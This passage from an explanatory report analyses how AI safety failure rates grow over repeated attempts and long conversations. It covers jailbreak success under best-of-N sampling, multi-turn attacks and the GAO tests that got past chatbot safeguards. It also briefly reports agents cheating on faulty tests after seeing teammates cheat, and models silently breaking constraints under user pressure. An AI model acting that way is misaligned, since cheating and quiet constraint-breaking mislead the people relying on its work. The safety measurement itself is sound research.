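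A single response out of 600 could also be a mistake by the judge, and a direct answer is not always harmful. The study also has a conflict of interest, because four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot that the study compared with the GPT models. Ash never answered a high-risk question directly, but much of its consistency came from rarely answering anything directly. It gave direct answers to only about 5% of the very-low-risk questions, such as the one about US states.

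### Questions that a model is free to answer

Models are also inconsistent on ordinary tests of ability, which don't involve refusals. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0, only because of how the software and hardware performed the calculations.

A single accuracy score can hide this kind of variation. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it fails the same 3% every time, it will also answer 97% of the questions correctly five times in a row. If it instead always answers 85% correctly and has a 20% chance of failing each of the others on any try, its single-try score is the same, but it will answer only about 90% of the questions correctly all five times. These are errors of ability, and a model that makes them may still refuse dangerous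 requests reliably.

### What repeated prompts leave out

There is little evidence on the strongest current models. Larsen tested only models with up to 12 billion parameters and leaves open whether larger ones are more consistent. McBain's models date from 2024, and even GPT-5.2 is well behind the best models of December 2026.

A chatbot's answers can also differ between its consumer app and its programming interface (API). Researchers usually use the API, which lets them automate thousands of runs but may bypass the app's safeguards. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* found that chatbots directly answered questions about the lethality of various methods 48% of the time through the API and 24% of the time through their apps. API tests may therefore overstate failure rates in the apps, but they remain relevant to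 products that other companies build on the API.

Judge errors become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. Of the 35,040 responses that both of Larsen's judge models labelled, one marked 1,955 (5.6%) as compliant and the other marked 2,915 (8.3%), but only 1,417 were marked compliant by both. If a judge wrongly marked one refusal in 200 as a failure, a model that never failed would appear to have a failure rate of 0.5%. People need to read the responses behind a rate that low before trusting it.

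Benchmark prompts also tend to be blunter than real messages. Stamatis and colleagues reviewed real conversations with Ash and found a user who had explained a private code, in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colours showed their intensity. When the user later sent only the symbols, a separate safety classifier missed them, but Ash's own model recognised the code and offered crisis resources. Sending those symbols 100 times as an opening message would reveal very little, because their meaning came from earlier in the conversation. A failure rate measured on opening messages may not reflect how a model behaves after an hour of conversation.

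## How fast does a small failure rate grow over turns and attempts?

A per-response failure rate measures the risk of a single reply, but conversations contain many replies, and anyone who gets a refusal can try again. The chance of at least one failure therefore grows with the number of turns or attempts. How fast it grows depends on whether failures are spread evenly or cluster in particular conversations and prompts.

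### When every turn carries the same risk

Suppose a model fails at each turn with probability p, and that turns are independent, so a failure at one turn doesn't change the odds at another. The chance of getting through one turn without a failure is 1 − p. For two turns it is (1 − p)², and for n turns (1 − p)^n. The remaining conversations contain at least one failure, so

P(at least one failure in n turns) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

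If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each turn, independently of the others, the chance of 20 clean turns is 0.99^20, or 0.82, so about 18% of 20-turn conversations contain a failure. Over 100 turns, about 63% do.

| Rate per turn | 20 turns | 100 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

For n turns with a failure rate of p per turn, the chance of at least one failure is close to n × p while that chance is small, so doubling the number of turns roughly doubles the risk. Growth then slows because more of the new failures happen in conversations that already had one. A model that fails on 1% of turns has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in 69 turns.

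Developers usually need the calculation in reverse. If no more than a share q of conversations may contain a failure, the rate per turn can be at most

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n).

To keep the chance of at least one failure in a 100-turn conversation below 1%, the failure rate per response, p, must be below about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Dividing the tolerable risk by the number of turns gives nearly the same answer.

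### Without assuming independence

Turns in real conversations influence one another, which is the subject of the next section. One limit holds anyway. The chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances:

P(at least one failure) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n.

The chance that a conversation contains at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the failure chances at each turn. This is called the union bound. Adding the chances counts a conversation with two failures twice, so the sum can overstate the true chance but never understate it. If the failure rate at each of 100 turns is at most 0.01%, then at most 1% of conversations contain a failure, however the turns affect each other. At a rate of 1% per turn over 100 turns, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

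In the earlier example of a company with 20-turn conversations and a 1% failure rate per response, the upper bound on the trajectory failure rate is 20%, and the actual rate can be that high. If turns were independent, the rate would be about 18%, so for short conversations, assuming independence gives an estimate close to the worst case.

An exact formula needs the hazard, the probability of failing at a turn given no failure before it. If h_t is the hazard at turn t, then

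P(at least one failure in n turns) = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_n).

In any conversation, the chance of getting through every turn without a failure is the chance of getting through turn 1, times the chance of then getting through turn 2, and so on. The hazard at turn t is the chance of failing there after no earlier failures, which can differ from the share of all responses that fail at turn t. If one conversation in 100 fails at every turn and the others never fail, 1% of responses fail at each turn, but the hazard is 1% at the first turn and zero afterwards. Using a 1% hazard at every turn would put the chance of at least one failure over 20 turns at 18%, when it is actually 1%.

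Different patterns of hazard over a conversation can also produce the same total failure rate. A hazard of 0.5% per turn for 50 turns and 1.5% for the next 50 gives a 63% chance of failure over 100 turns, as does a constant 1%. After 50 turns, though, the model with the rising hazard has failed in 22% of conversations and the model with the constant hazard in 39%.

Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, analysed AI agents' results on tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. Ord found that a constant hazard fitted the results fairly well. Under a constant hazard, an agent's chance of failing in the next minute is the same however far it has got, and its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours would complete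 99% of tasks that take about 9 minutes.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted the curve

P(no failure by time t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Every agent had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. With k = 0.6, the agent that completes half of all 10-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 30 seconds. Ord warns that another curve fits the data slightly better and puts the 99% point 20 times further out, so performance at high reliability remains very uncertain. These are failures to finish a task, not lapses in safety, but they are a good reason not to extrapolate from a 50% failure rate to a 1% one.

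A group's hazard can fall even if none of its members improve. In the 2025 essay, Ord points out that this happens when each person has a constant hazard but the hazards differ, because the people with higher hazards drop out early and those with lower hazards remain. The same happens with harmful prompts when someone tries each of them many times.

### When prompts differ in risk

Suppose a tester tries each of many harmful prompts 100 times, and the average failure rate is 1%. If every prompt has a failure rate of exactly 1%, the first formula applies and about 63% of prompts fail at least once. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, only 1% fail at least once.

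Real prompts usually lie somewhere in between, and statisticians often describe such a spread of rates with a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density at rate p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

The average of a Beta(α, β) distribution is α / (α + β). Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.1, 9.9) therefore both average 1%, but failure rates vary much more between prompts under the second. About two thirds of its prompts fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, compared with 9% under Beta(1, 99), and a few prompts with very high failure rates bring its average up to 1%.

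The share of broken prompts is easy to derive for Beta(1, 99). With α = 1, the first factor disappears and the density is 99(1 − p)^98, where the 99 makes the total probability equal 1. A prompt with rate p gets through 100 attempts unbroken with probability (1 − p)^100. Averaging over all prompts gives

∫ 99(1 − p)^98 × (1 − p)^100 dp = 99 ∫ (1 − p)^198 dp = 99/199,

with p running from 0 to 1. About 49.7% of prompts are still unbroken, so about 50% have broken. For n attempts, the unbroken share is 99 / (99 + n).

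Hazards give the same answer without calculus. Under Beta(1, 99), the hazard is 1/100 at the first attempt, 1/101 at the second and 1/199 at the hundredth. The chance of no failure is the product

99/100 × 100/101 × … × 198/199,

in which everything cancels except 99/199. The hazard has almost halved by then, although no prompt has become any safer. Weak prompts have simply broken and left the group.

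For other values of α and β, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the exact result:

unbroken share after N attempts = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For Beta(0.1, 9.9) and 100 attempts this is 0.78, so 22% of prompts break.

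| Attempts per prompt | All prompts at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

After ten attempts the three columns are still close, and a test with a few dozen prompts could easily miss the difference. After 1,000 attempts they are very different. For any given average failure rate, the most prompts break when they all have the same rate, so when rates vary, putting the average into the simple formula overstates how many prompts will break.

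The simple formula still works when many people each send one harmful prompt, chosen independently at random. With 100 people, the chance that at least one gets a harmful response is 63% in all three columns, because each prompt has an average risk of 1%. A company can therefore use the average to estimate the chance that any user will get a harmful response, but it needs the spread of risk across prompts to estimate how many kinds of harmful request a persistent user could get answered.

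### From exponential decay to a power law

The Beta examples also help to explain a pattern that puzzled researchers. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts or test cases in which an adversary gets the forbidden behaviour, and ASR@k is the share of cases broken within k attempts. For a single prompt, the chance of remaining unbroken is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially: every extra 100 attempts multiplies it by the same factor. Across whole sets of prompts, two studies from 2024 found a much slower decline. One gave models repeated tries at mathematics problems, and the other made repeated attempts to get past models' safeguards. In both, the average followed

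−log(ASR@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

with success at mathematics in place of ASR in the first study. When most prompts have broken, the left side is nearly equal to the unbroken share. This is a power law, in which multiplying the number of attempts by ten always multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the data from both studies item by item. Individual problems and prompts did follow the exponential curve. The power law appeared only in the average, because many items had tiny success rates and took far more attempts to succeed than the others.

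The prompts still unbroken after k attempts are roughly those with a per-attempt failure rate below 1/k. If the density of failure rates p near zero is C × p^(b − 1), the share of prompts below 1/k is (C/b) × k^(−b), a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove a precise version of this: under mild conditions, the power law holds if and only if the density has this form near zero.

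For a Beta distribution, b equals α. Once the number of attempts is large, making ten times as many reduces the number of unbroken prompts to a tenth under Beta(1, 99), but only to 79% under Beta(0.1, 9.9). This is why the last column of the table climbs so slowly.

The theory also explains an exception in the 2024 data, Llama 3 8B, which failed faster than any power law would predict. Every prompt had produced a failure within the available number of attempts, so there was no group of prompts with very low failure rates to slow the average.

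### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show why fitting a straight line to a small test and extending it forecasts badly. The method relies on the fact that a power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. But the points on the line come from the same samples, so they are not independent evidence, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also begin only after more attempts than the test included. In their experiments, straight-line forecasts sometimes gave success rates above 100%.

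They instead fitted a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each item, and spent more of their samples on the items with the fewest successes. Those items matter most because the forecast at high k depends almost entirely on how many items have rates close to zero. Whether a model fails on a weak prompt 25% or 75% of the time barely affects the forecast, since it will fail within a few attempts either way. Their forecasts came closest to the results of 10,000 real samples per item, on harmful prompts as well as mathematics and programming problems.

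Feng and colleagues developed a similar method, called SABER, specifically for attacks on safeguards. For large N, their exact formula simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

If a tester has already measured ASR@n with a smaller number of attempts n, the constant in brackets cancels out:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 75% of prompts break within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.37. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken 25% by 10^(−0.37), or 0.43, which leaves about 11% unbroken and gives a forecast of 89% broken. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, risk grows slowly when α is small, although they say at one point that it grows rapidly.

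They tested SABER on 159 harmful prompts with two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B), three automated ways of varying the prompts and two judge models, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per prompt to establish the true ASR@1000, then forecast it from only 100 of those attempts. SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that put each prompt's observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N.

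The simpler method underestimates the risk because it counts a prompt with no failures in 100 attempts as perfectly safe. A prompt with a true failure rate of 0.2% per attempt will show no failures in 100 attempts 82% of the time, but it has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. In one combination, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

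SABER's average error is impressively low, but the test was fairly easy. In half of the combinations the true figure was above 97%, which suits a formula that always rises towards 100%. The forecast also extrapolated only tenfold beyond the data. The largest error was six points, with a forecast of 82.5% against a true figure of 88.6%. The Beta assumption passed statistical checks in nine combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two.

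The Beta model doesn't allow for prompts that never break. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of such prompts, which would make ASR level off at 1 − π. But a test of 100 attempts can't distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in 100,000, so π would be largely a guess.

The formulas give a good reason not to rank models by single attempts. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, one way of varying prompts was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. The ranking of two models can also reverse. After 100 attempts per prompt, a model that fails 2% of the time on average, with rates across prompts following Beta(0.1, 4.9), would have failed at least once on 27% of prompts, while a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt would have failed at least once on 63%.

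### The dispute over the power law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) challenges the power law. In Biroli's data, the exponent kept rising with the number of attempts, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, whereas under a power law it would settle at a fixed value. Biroli attributes the rise to the spread of rates across prompts, which looked log-normal (the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve). A log-normal distribution has far fewer prompts with rates extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution with a small α, so the resistant prompts run out faster and the decline keeps getting steeper.

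Biroli fitted both kinds of statistical model to results from up to 100 attempts and compared their forecasts with results up to 10,000. On two Qwen language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the log-normal forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' Beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller language model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to around 300 attempts and differed in accuracy only once the unbroken share fell below one in 1,000, which is less than half a prompt out of 400.

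The Beta model may be good enough for forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000. Beyond that, it will probably understate the risk because it assumes too many nearly unbreakable prompts. Feng and colleagues report that their own remaining errors also tend to be underestimates.

A second disagreement concerns what happens after very many attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the unbroken share sometimes falls as

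C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The first factor after the constant is the power law, and the second is an exponential decline that eventually dominates. The exponential decline appears when even the safest prompts have some minimum chance of failing, which μ measures. If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. In Halder and colleagues' tests, attacks produced the exponential decline in a weak model, Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law.

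Biroli argues that the turn can come from having a limited number of test prompts. With P prompts, the measured unbroken share is

(1/P) × [(1 − p_1)^N + (1 − p_2)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N].

Once N is large enough, the most resistant prompt contributes nearly all of this sum, and a single prompt's contribution always declines exponentially. Biroli tested this explanation by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the prompts. The turn to exponential decline came later in larger subsets, as expected if dataset size caused it. Dataset size explains the late turn but not the rising exponent, which Biroli attributes to the log-normal spread.

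The subset test is persuasive for Biroli's data, but it doesn't settle what happened in Halder and colleagues' experiments. There, the turn appeared after they added text optimised to weaken the model's safeguards, and such text could actually raise the minimum failure rate of every prompt. Biroli's evidence also comes from open models with at most 9 billion parameters and a single collection of prompts.

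Long forecasts depend heavily on the choice of formula. Suppose 10% of prompts are unbroken after 1,000 attempts. If the unbroken share falls as a power law with a fixed exponent of 0.5, about 3% of prompts will remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts. If every prompt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken on each attempt, at most about 0.001% will remain. If the last 10% are unbreakable, the share will stay at 10%. A test that stopped at 1,000 attempts might be consistent with all three assumptions.

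Judge errors add to the uncertainty because they accumulate over attempts, just as real failures do. After 100 attempts per prompt, a judge that wrongly marks one refusal in 200 as a failure, independently each time, would have recorded at least one failure for 39% of the prompts that a model always refuses. After 1,000 attempts, the figure would be 99%. In Biroli's experiments, one judge marked 4.4% of responses as unsafe and another marked 0.3% of the same responses. People who checked samples of the flagged responses considered 14% of the first judge's to be harmful and 79% of the second's. The log-normal forecasts remained more accurate than the Beta ones with the stricter judge, so the argument about the shape of the curve still holds, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the judge.

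### Retries, memory and adaptation

All the formulas with a fixed p assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of failure. Resending a prompt in a new conversation comes close to this, except at temperature 0, where 100 attempts may be little more likely to produce a failure than one.

Turns in the same conversation are not independent. A refusal still in the context could make another refusal more likely, and a partial answer could make a fuller one more likely. Multiplying each turn's chance of not failing, given no earlier failure, still gives the chance of no failure overall, but a tester has to measure those chances in real conversations.

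An adversary can also adapt, for example by rewriting a prompt after seeing how the model refused it. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods, in which one attempt shapes the next. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 33%, compared with 18% if it stays at 1%. Providers can limit the number of attempts by suspending an account after several refused requests, although an adversary with many accounts can still make some of the lost attempts.

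## Does a model become more likely to give way as a conversation goes on?

A long conversation is more likely to contain a failure than a short one, even if the chance of failing at each turn, given no earlier failure, stays constant. This chance, called the hazard, may also rise as the conversation goes on, which is known as drift. Repeated chances and drift both produce late failures but call for different precautions.

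### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a user sends 100 messages to a model that has a 1% chance of failing at each turn. The chance of at least one failure is 63%, whether the messages are sent in one conversation or in five conversations of 20 turns. Now suppose the chance of failing is 0.02% at turn 1 and rises by 0.02 percentage points each turn, reaching 2% at turn 100. The chance of at least one failure is then 64% in one long conversation, but 19% across five short ones. Starting new conversations therefore greatly reduces the risk when the chance of failing rises with each turn, but has no effect when that chance is constant.

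| Turns so far | At least one failure, constant hazard of 1% | At least one failure, hazard rising from 0.02% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 4.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 23% |
| 100 | 63% | 64% |

The two columns are almost equal after 100 turns, so a tester has to measure the hazard at each turn, which is the chance that a model gives way at that turn if it hasn't already. The hazard stays flat if the model is only getting more chances to give way, and rises if the model is drifting.

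Some drift can occur without raising the hazard, because the most vulnerable conversations drop out early, just as weak prompts do over many attempts. A rising hazard is therefore stronger evidence of drift than it looks.

The messages may also get harder to handle. Someone who has been refused may push harder the next time, so the model may fail more often at turn 9 than at turn 3 because the message at turn 9 is more difficult. A fair test of conversation length compares conversations with the same number of turns but different messages.

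### Constraints under pressure

Kruthof (2026) made this comparison in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources or a minimum sample size. In the pressure condition, the user kept asking for improvements, with messages like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". In the neutral condition, the user wrote only "Continue." A judge model scored each proposal from 0 to 4 on how well it kept to the constraints. Any score below 4 counted as a failure, so a proposal could fail by stretching a single constraint.

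Kruthof scored two of the models turn by turn, with 38 runs per condition. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed in 42.1% of runs at turn 1, 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. GPT-5.4 started at 7.9%, never went above 21.1% and ended at 10.5%.

If a broken constraint always stayed broken, a constant hazard of 42.1% per turn would put Flash-Lite's failure rate at 66% by turn 2 and about 93% by turn 5. Its failures rose faster than this at first, then more slowly. By turn 2, 30 runs had failed when about 25 would be expected, a difference too small to be convincing on its own. The neutral condition, in which the user only wrote "Continue.", is better evidence. It gave the models just as many chances to break a constraint, but average adherence across the two models did not fall between turn 1 and turn 5. The user's requests mattered much more than the number of turns.

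The levelling-off after turn 2 has at least two possible explanations. The first push may have the largest effect, or the briefs that are easiest to break may break first. *Drift No More?* also found that models settled at a stable distance from their original instructions instead of drifting steadily further, but it measured changes in word probabilities, not broken constraints.

Forgetting doesn't explain the failures. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the constraints in the copy, so that its answer could not affect the real run. In the runs scored turn by turn, recall was at least 99.7% throughout. The conversations also filled at most 6.3% of a model's context window. Making the models restate the brief at two points during the conversation cut Qwen3-235B's failure rate from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell only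 from 93.4% to 92.1%.

It is less clear how serious these failures were. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 91% of the failed pressure runs at 3, meaning a constraint was stretched or handled ambiguously. A stricter judge put GPT-5.4's final failure rate at 42.1% instead of 7.9%. A model that rechecked 50 of the constraints marked as stretched or broken agreed about 6, disagreed about 19 and couldn't decide on 25. But human raters, who didn't know which condition a proposal came from, found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The effect of pressure is therefore more certain than any model's exact failure rate.

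Some of these failures may also happen because the model obeys the newest message, which asks for another component that could use up the budget. Kruthof accepts that this may be part of the explanation, but points out that final failure rates under identical messages ranged from 7.9% to 93.4%, so models differ in how they handle the conflict. A good response would add the component and say that it broke the limit, or ask the user which mattered more. The models almost never did either. In 282 cases where the judge marked a commercial model's proposal as departing from a constraint, the model openly renegotiated the constraint only twice.

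### Errors already in the conversation

Drift could also come from the model's own earlier mistakes. A model learns to produce likely continuations of text, and the most likely continuation of a conversation full of errors may be another error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, and they tested it with a task simple enough to isolate the effect.

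Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% on each turn would complete 15 turns without a mistake in 86% of runs.

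Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy at each turn. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. When none were wrong, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation did some harm by itself. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they added more errors to the history. Repeated chances to fail cannot explain this difference, because the turn number was the same in every version. This is the clearest evidence of drift among these studies, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly.

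Larger models still showed self-conditioning, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not. The result therefore applies less to current systems, many of which reason this way. Adding numbers is also very different from refusing a harmful request. The experiment didn't test the closest equivalent for safety, which would be a partial answer that makes a fuller answer more likely at the next turn.

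Errors made by others may have a similar effect. As noted earlier, 94% of normally honest agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. But a difference in instructions can also increase cheating. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time on a programming task with a faulty test. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that check, the increase would have looked like an effect of working in a team. Comparisons between short and long conversations can mislead in the same way if the instructions differ.

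### Lost ability and lost reliability

A drop in average performance can mean that a model has become worse at a task, or that its results vary more between runs. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tried to separate the two. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models with ten runs per instruction, more than 200,000 conversations in total.

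Average performance fell by 39% compared with giving the models the full instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main problem. Repeated chances can't explain the fall either. They worked in the model's favour, because the software checked every complete answer and ended the conversation as soon as one was correct.

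Laban and Hayashi define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, which is close to its best result in ten runs. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers therefore conclude that the models mostly lost reliability rather than ability.

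That conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, scored 100 or 0. On these tasks, a model that solves a problem in eight of ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, and so does a model that solves it in two of ten. Aptitude can therefore stay at 100 despite a large loss of ability, as long as the model still succeeds occasionally. The results do show that models often succeeded in one conversation and failed in another with the same information, which is the pattern that matters for occasional compliance.

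In a smaller experiment, the researchers split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models tested (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) became much less reliable with only two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. Laban and Hayashi suggest that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. This resembles self-conditioning, but it is triggered by missing information rather than the length of the conversation.

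Lowering the temperature helped little when the information arrived in pieces. Reducing it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 41.0 to 31.8 points, compared with a drop from 17.8 to 2.8 when the full instruction was in one message. A small difference in an early response changes the context for every later one, so two conversations can end up very different even if there is very little randomness at each turn.

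Reasoning did not help in this experiment, unlike in Sinha and colleagues' adding task. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 deteriorated about as much as the other models. This may be because the adding task gave the model everything it needed at each turn, so careful reasoning could correct for a bad history. Here, reasoning could not supply facts that the user hadn't mentioned yet. Laban and Hayashi also found that longer responses contained more assumptions.

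### Single prompts against repeated attacks

The studies so far concern arithmetic, research plans and ordinary tasks. For harmful requests, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. They gave each model 2,006 single prompts, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's responses. The attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply for some models and fell for others:

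| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Repeated chances alone could explain the ninefold rise in GPT-5.4's rate, so the rise doesn't prove that its safeguards weaken during a conversation. If each message had the single-turn success rate of 2.74%, an attack of about ten messages would produce the higher rate of 24.68%. For Claude Opus 4.5, about five messages would be enough. The attackers also adapted, so later messages may have been harder to refuse. Conley and Chang break the results down by strategy and subject but not by turn, so a hazard can't be calculated from them.

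Success rates for attacks on Amazon's Nova models were 26 to 35 percentage points lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. A longer attack is at least as likely to succeed at some point as its first message is on its own. The rates therefore could not have fallen this far if every multi-turn attack had opened with one of the single-turn prompts and both tests had used the same scoring. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of prompts differ in difficulty, at least for these models. That difference could also account for part of the increases in other models.

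The multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations, and a conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. GPT-5.4's 24.68% could therefore mean that about a quarter of conversations contained a successful attack, or that nearly all of them did. The 466 attacks per model also came from only about 97 conversations. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the rates are less precise than they would be with 466 independent attacks.

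Conley and Chang chose many of the prompts because they were likely to succeed, and they tested models without the filters that a finished product might have. Cisco also sells AI security products, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise weaknesses. These are good reasons not to treat the rates as the risk in everyday use. The report's practical conclusion still holds, because a model's rank on single prompts was clearly a poor guide to its rank under repeated attack.

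Two comparisons within the multi-turn test avoid the problem of mismatched prompts. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47%, while its single-turn rate fell proportionally less, from 34.15% to 23.98%. This fits the idea that reasoning makes a model less dependent on the earlier conversation, although reasoning could also help the model recognise a disguised request. The second comparison is between the five attack strategies. Gradual escalation, which relies most on a slow build-up, succeeded least often, at 20.0% across all models, and role-play succeeded most often, at 29.9%. If these models were mainly vulnerable to slow build-up, one would expect gradual escalation to succeed more often than role-play.

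Conley and Chang also cite 2025 work by Singhania and colleagues, which found that models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one. This increase could also occur without drift. With a low, constant chance of failure on each turn, at least one failure would be almost five times as likely over five turns as over one, an increase of nearly 400%.

### Long conversations with deployed chatbots

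OpenAI has described drift in its own product. In an August 2025 post about safeguards in long conversations, published after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, it wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own safeguards, and OpenAI can see far more long conversations than outside researchers can. But it gave no failure rates by turn, so the post supports the claim that drift occurs but doesn't measure it.

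OpenAI reported improvements in long conversations in May 2026 but gave no starting rates, so the results don't settle whether a model becomes more likely to give way as a conversation goes on. If the 50% improvement in suicide and self-harm cases is relative, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave unsafe responses in 70% or 10% of cases. A model can also fail these tests even if its safeguards haven't weakened, because it treats the latest message as if it stood alone.

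Starting a new conversation removes whatever in the old one was making the model more likely to fail, but it also removes the user's earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. In the company's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

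Outside investigators have also shown that a chatbot can refuse and later give way. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but within 12 hours each had still produced information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO checked the information with experts and judged it feasible.

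The result is serious, but it provides little evidence about drift. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that the investigators' prepared prompts failed on every platform and that they then improvised follow-ups based on the responses. They therefore had many chances and changed their messages as they went. They also stopped each test once they had potentially feasible information, so the decisive failure by the model comes at the end of the test whether its chance of giving way at each turn rises, falls or stays the same.

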